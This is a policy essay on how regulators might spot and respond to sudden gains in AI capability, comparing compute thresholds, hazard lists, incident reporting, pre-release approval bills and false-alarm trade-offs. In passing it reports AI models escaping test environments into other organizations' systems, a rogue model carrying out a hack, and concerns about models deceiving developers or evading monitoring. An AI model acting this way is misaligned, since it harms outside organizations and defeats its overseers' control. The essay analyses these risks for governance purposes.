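Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone may miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

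Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a fifth every year, and that a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today. It would take 6 × 10²⁵ in a year, which is below California's threshold, and 2.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below Europe's too. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold gains about 17 months before legislators have to cut it again. Each cut also brings in more small developers whose models pose no unusual danger.

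Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that this computing and improvements made after pretraining have produced large recent gains in mathematics, programming and science. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

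The AI Act has a partial remedy. Its threshold only creates a presumption that a model is powerful enough to need extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It could therefore cover a small model that is very strong in one area, if somebody had noticed that strength. Neither threshold helps a hospital or a bank know what to prepare for, since two models trained with the same amount of computing could be good at quite different things.

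### Ability in a named field

Developers that sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice agree to assess four dangers in every covered model: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must also define levels of risk by what a model can do and estimate when their models will reach a higher level. That estimate is the closest thing in current rules to an official measure of warning time, but the developer makes it, and forecasts of AI abilities have a poor record.

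The White House Accord also names specific risks to monitor. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Lists like these would have caught the hacking jump of April 2026, because both include cyberattacks. They are less suited to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found later in the year. In a typical hacking test, a model tries to break into a network, whereas these weaknesses were mathematical. A model could pass every test on the list while becoming good enough at research mathematics to undermine encryption. The lists are even less suited to the jump in AI's ability to complete freelance projects, because neither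 includes doing people's jobs as a hazard. Signatories to the code are also asked to look for other serious risks, but this depends on their ability to imagine them.

A rule can also cover the right field and still take effect too late. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress and Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

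A high bar makes sense for blocking a product, which is a drastic step, but it is too high for starting to prepare. If a hospital needs ten months to improve its defences, a finding that the danger is imminent comes about ten months too late. A law could set two bars, with the lower one only requiring the government to warn the institutions at risk.

### Incidents

An incident is the hardest trigger to dispute because it has already happened. In July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, members of the House of Representatives proposed a power to shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Accord's language about unintended hacking also followed incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had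 disclosed their own incidents.

Incidents reveal strengths to regulators, including ones they hadn't thought to list, but not strengths that nobody has used yet or that a criminal has used without being caught. Waiting for the first incident defeats the purpose of regulating an ability that could cause an epidemic.

Reports of near misses can alert regulators to a dangerous ability earlier than reports of harm alone. If an ability causes one harmful incident every two years on average, and ten near misses for each, a regulator would wait an average of two years for the first report of harm, but less than three months if near misses were also reported. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of its definitions of such incidents require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows an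 increased risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped a test environment and entered another company's network without hurting anyone might not qualify.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference (2026), assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential channels.

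### Approval before release

The bills that appeared in late 2026 go further than any existing American law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would.

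Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version of it was before the House in July as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo (2026), *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

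The SAFE draft also covers internal use, which the events of 2026 suggest is important. OpenAI's many mathematical results came from an unreleased model, as did the cryptographic discoveries, so a rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered either. Internal use also matters because AI that speeds up AI research can have large effects before any customer sees it. The SAFE draft would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

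Even when testing is compulsory, evaluators find only what they look for and have time to find. METR had only ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. Evaluators who work inside a company all year should do better, because they could follow a model through training and choose new tests as it improved.

The main problem with the SAFE draft is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, AI had not yet won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold during the wait. But setting up a competent regulator takes time, and a rushed one might test the wrong things.

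The White House Accord has shorter deadlines. Signatories are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines could be short because the Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Axios similarly summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves" in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs takes the opposite view in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

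### The evidence dilemma

Whichever trigger legislators choose, they have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier summarizes it, acting too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

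The 2026 edition describes AI's abilities as "jagged". It says that leading systems excel in difficult fields but still fail at tasks that look simpler, such as some kinds of counting, spatial reasoning and recovering from errors in long tasks. Xavier takes this to mean that officials can't treat an excellent benchmark score as proof that a system is reliable.

That is the right lesson for a ministry deciding whether to let AI assess benefit claims, but a ministry worried about misuse has more to fear from what AI does well. The examples are also out of date, since the report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

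Because AI capabilities are uneven, the evidence of harm differs from field to field, and a government that waited for a single verdict on whether AI was dangerous would act too late in some fields and too early in others. AI-enabled scams and fraud already cause documented harm, so Xavier would introduce safeguards against them now and use monitoring and preset triggers for risks that are still emerging. The World Internet Conference also matches the response to the type of harm. It recommends quick containment for frequent harms, long-term monitoring for slow ones such as effects on employment, and testing before release for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

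Officials can sort risks this way only where they have some evidence. In a field that nobody tests, they may not realize they face a dilemma, because an absence of bad results looks much like safety. A developer's inability argument can mislead them in the same way once the tests behind it are out of date.

### A failure everyone could see

A regulator can act quickly when a weakness is public, as California did with driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

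Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But this average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, such as a closed freeway where they may meet workers on foot. California responded fairly precisely by stopping Waymo's freeway driving, where the problem had appeared, and letting it continue on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

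The ban was cautious, but it could also lead to injuries. An 82% reduction means that human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile. If the same figure held on freeways, sending those passengers back to human drivers would cause more injuries for as long as the ban lasted. Nobody can tell from the average whether it does. A regulator might still reasonably insist on a fix first.

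Regulators could act easily because the failure happened on a public road, the company responsible was obvious, and California already had the power to restrict its permit. Engineers could also see from the incident what to fix. Untested strengths are harder to regulate because nobody can tell whether a model could break into a hospital's computers until someone tries. There is no incident for a passenger to film, the hospital doesn't know it is at risk, and anyone who finds the ability by accident may prefer to keep quiet. Officials also have less incentive to look for such abilities. An official who ignored a car driving at a roadblock would be blamed for the next crash, but few people would blame one for failing to order a hacking test that nobody had suggested.

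How quickly regulators respond depends more on how visible a problem is than on whether it is a weakness or a strength. Politicians proposed a law within days after an OpenAI model's hack became public, and financial authorities held emergency meetings after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Testing can make a strength visible before it does harm. To respond to test results as quickly as California acted, regulators would also need something like its permit system, with the legal power to impose a narrow restriction.

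### Resilience or restriction?

Even with perfect information, regulators would have to decide how to respond. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI will change the labour market slowly. But he is much more worried about hacking and biological weapons, because AI can quickly become dangerous in many new fields through abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. In passages that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, Thompson argues that this danger could justify "extraordinary" rules, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous.

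Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and would demand stronger justification for it, the more it restricts people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

By this test, SB 53 is fairly ordinary. A legislature passed it, and it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. The MONITOR Act would restrict companies before any harm occurred, but Congress would have to pass it first. An emergency order that stopped all releases would be extraordinary in every respect. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on the scale.

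Opponents of restricting AI capabilities argue that, in practice, restriction delays their spread by only months. Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, even with a scarce material to control, and AI has no equivalent. To delay the spread of an ability for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps ordinary customers' access to closed ones. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo those restrictions and leave society unprepared.

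They also point to earlier overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The American government also once restricted exports of encryption software, which now protects online banking and shopping, but courts and later administrations undid those restrictions. In both cases, officials correctly saw that a technology could help criminals but underestimated how much restricting it would hurt everyone else.

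Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were rough and that teenagers once brought down major websites.

This comparison covers only part of what changed in 2026. The older tools found flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Defenders gain less from that skill, and repairs to open-source software are already far behind. A hospital whose defenses take three years to improve would not be protected from an open-weight model released in six months.

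Thompson's argument also has a weakness. If nobody can predict which dangerous ability will appear next, nobody can write a precise ban on it. Unpredictability is a reason for broad restrictions on powerful models, which are the most burdensome kind, or for general defences such as offline backups and disease monitoring. It gives little support to a narrow ban on a known danger, because such a ban depends on prediction. The case for restriction is strongest where a single event, such as an engineered epidemic, could kill a great many people.

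Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defenders would use the few months that restriction provides. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in resilience, and they blame a policymaking system with too many veto points. Resilience, they argue, needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. That explains why restriction is tempting, but it also makes resilience, their preferred remedy, less likely to arrive in time.

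### Better warnings and their false alarms

Field-by-field monitoring would address the problem of uneven capabilities, which compute thresholds miss and fixed lists only partly solve. A testing body would publish an uncapped capability profile for each important model, including unreleased ones, and regularly add fields. Xavier suggests that public institutions track how long AI can work alone, which tools it can use and how reliable it is in each field, and review their rules every three or six months.

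Measures of how AI is being built could supplement the profile. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would show that progress was about to speed up, but not which of AI's strong areas would grow next. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk staff's. Kaplan, who had discussed training loss as a possible basis for limits, would likewise combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

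Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, gives them time to act on a warning. A better version would pay for repairs in open-source projects and include suppliers to hospitals, schools and power companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan also want to help. But each extra partner increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. The Accord's layers of control apply to the developers' own models, and none gives defenders a head start.

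Plans agreed in advance would save the time that institutions now spend deciding what a result means. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers, under which a particular ability or pattern of misuse automatically leads to stricter access, independent review or suspension. A useful plan would name the test, the score, the action, the person responsible and the budget. It should also have an expiry date, in case the test stops being informative, as SWE-bench Verified did.

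Testing for dangerous capabilities produces false alarms, and uneven progress makes them more common because regulators have more fields to watch. Suppose a regulator tests 20 fields every three months, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous jump. If one such jump occurs each year, the regulator's 80 annual tests would produce about four false alarms for every real jump.

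| When the regulator acts | Real jumps detected per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarming test | 0.8 | about 4 | 17% |
| After two in a row | 0.64 | about 0.2 | 76% |

If the regulator blocked a model after every alarm, it would usually be wrong, and companies and legislators would soon stop listening. False alarms can also do direct harm, for example by prompting hasty patches. Repeating the test removes most false alarms, as long as the two tests don't share a flaw, but it takes time and means missing more than a third of the real jumps.

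A regulator can avoid much of this trade-off by taking more disruptive action only when the evidence is stronger. One alarm could trigger a second test and a confidential message to the defenders most at risk, who could check their backups and bring forward repairs they already needed. Two alarms could trigger a short delay in release while defenders get access. Blocking the model would require even stronger evidence, unless the possible harm was so large and irreversible that even a 17% chance of a real danger was too high.
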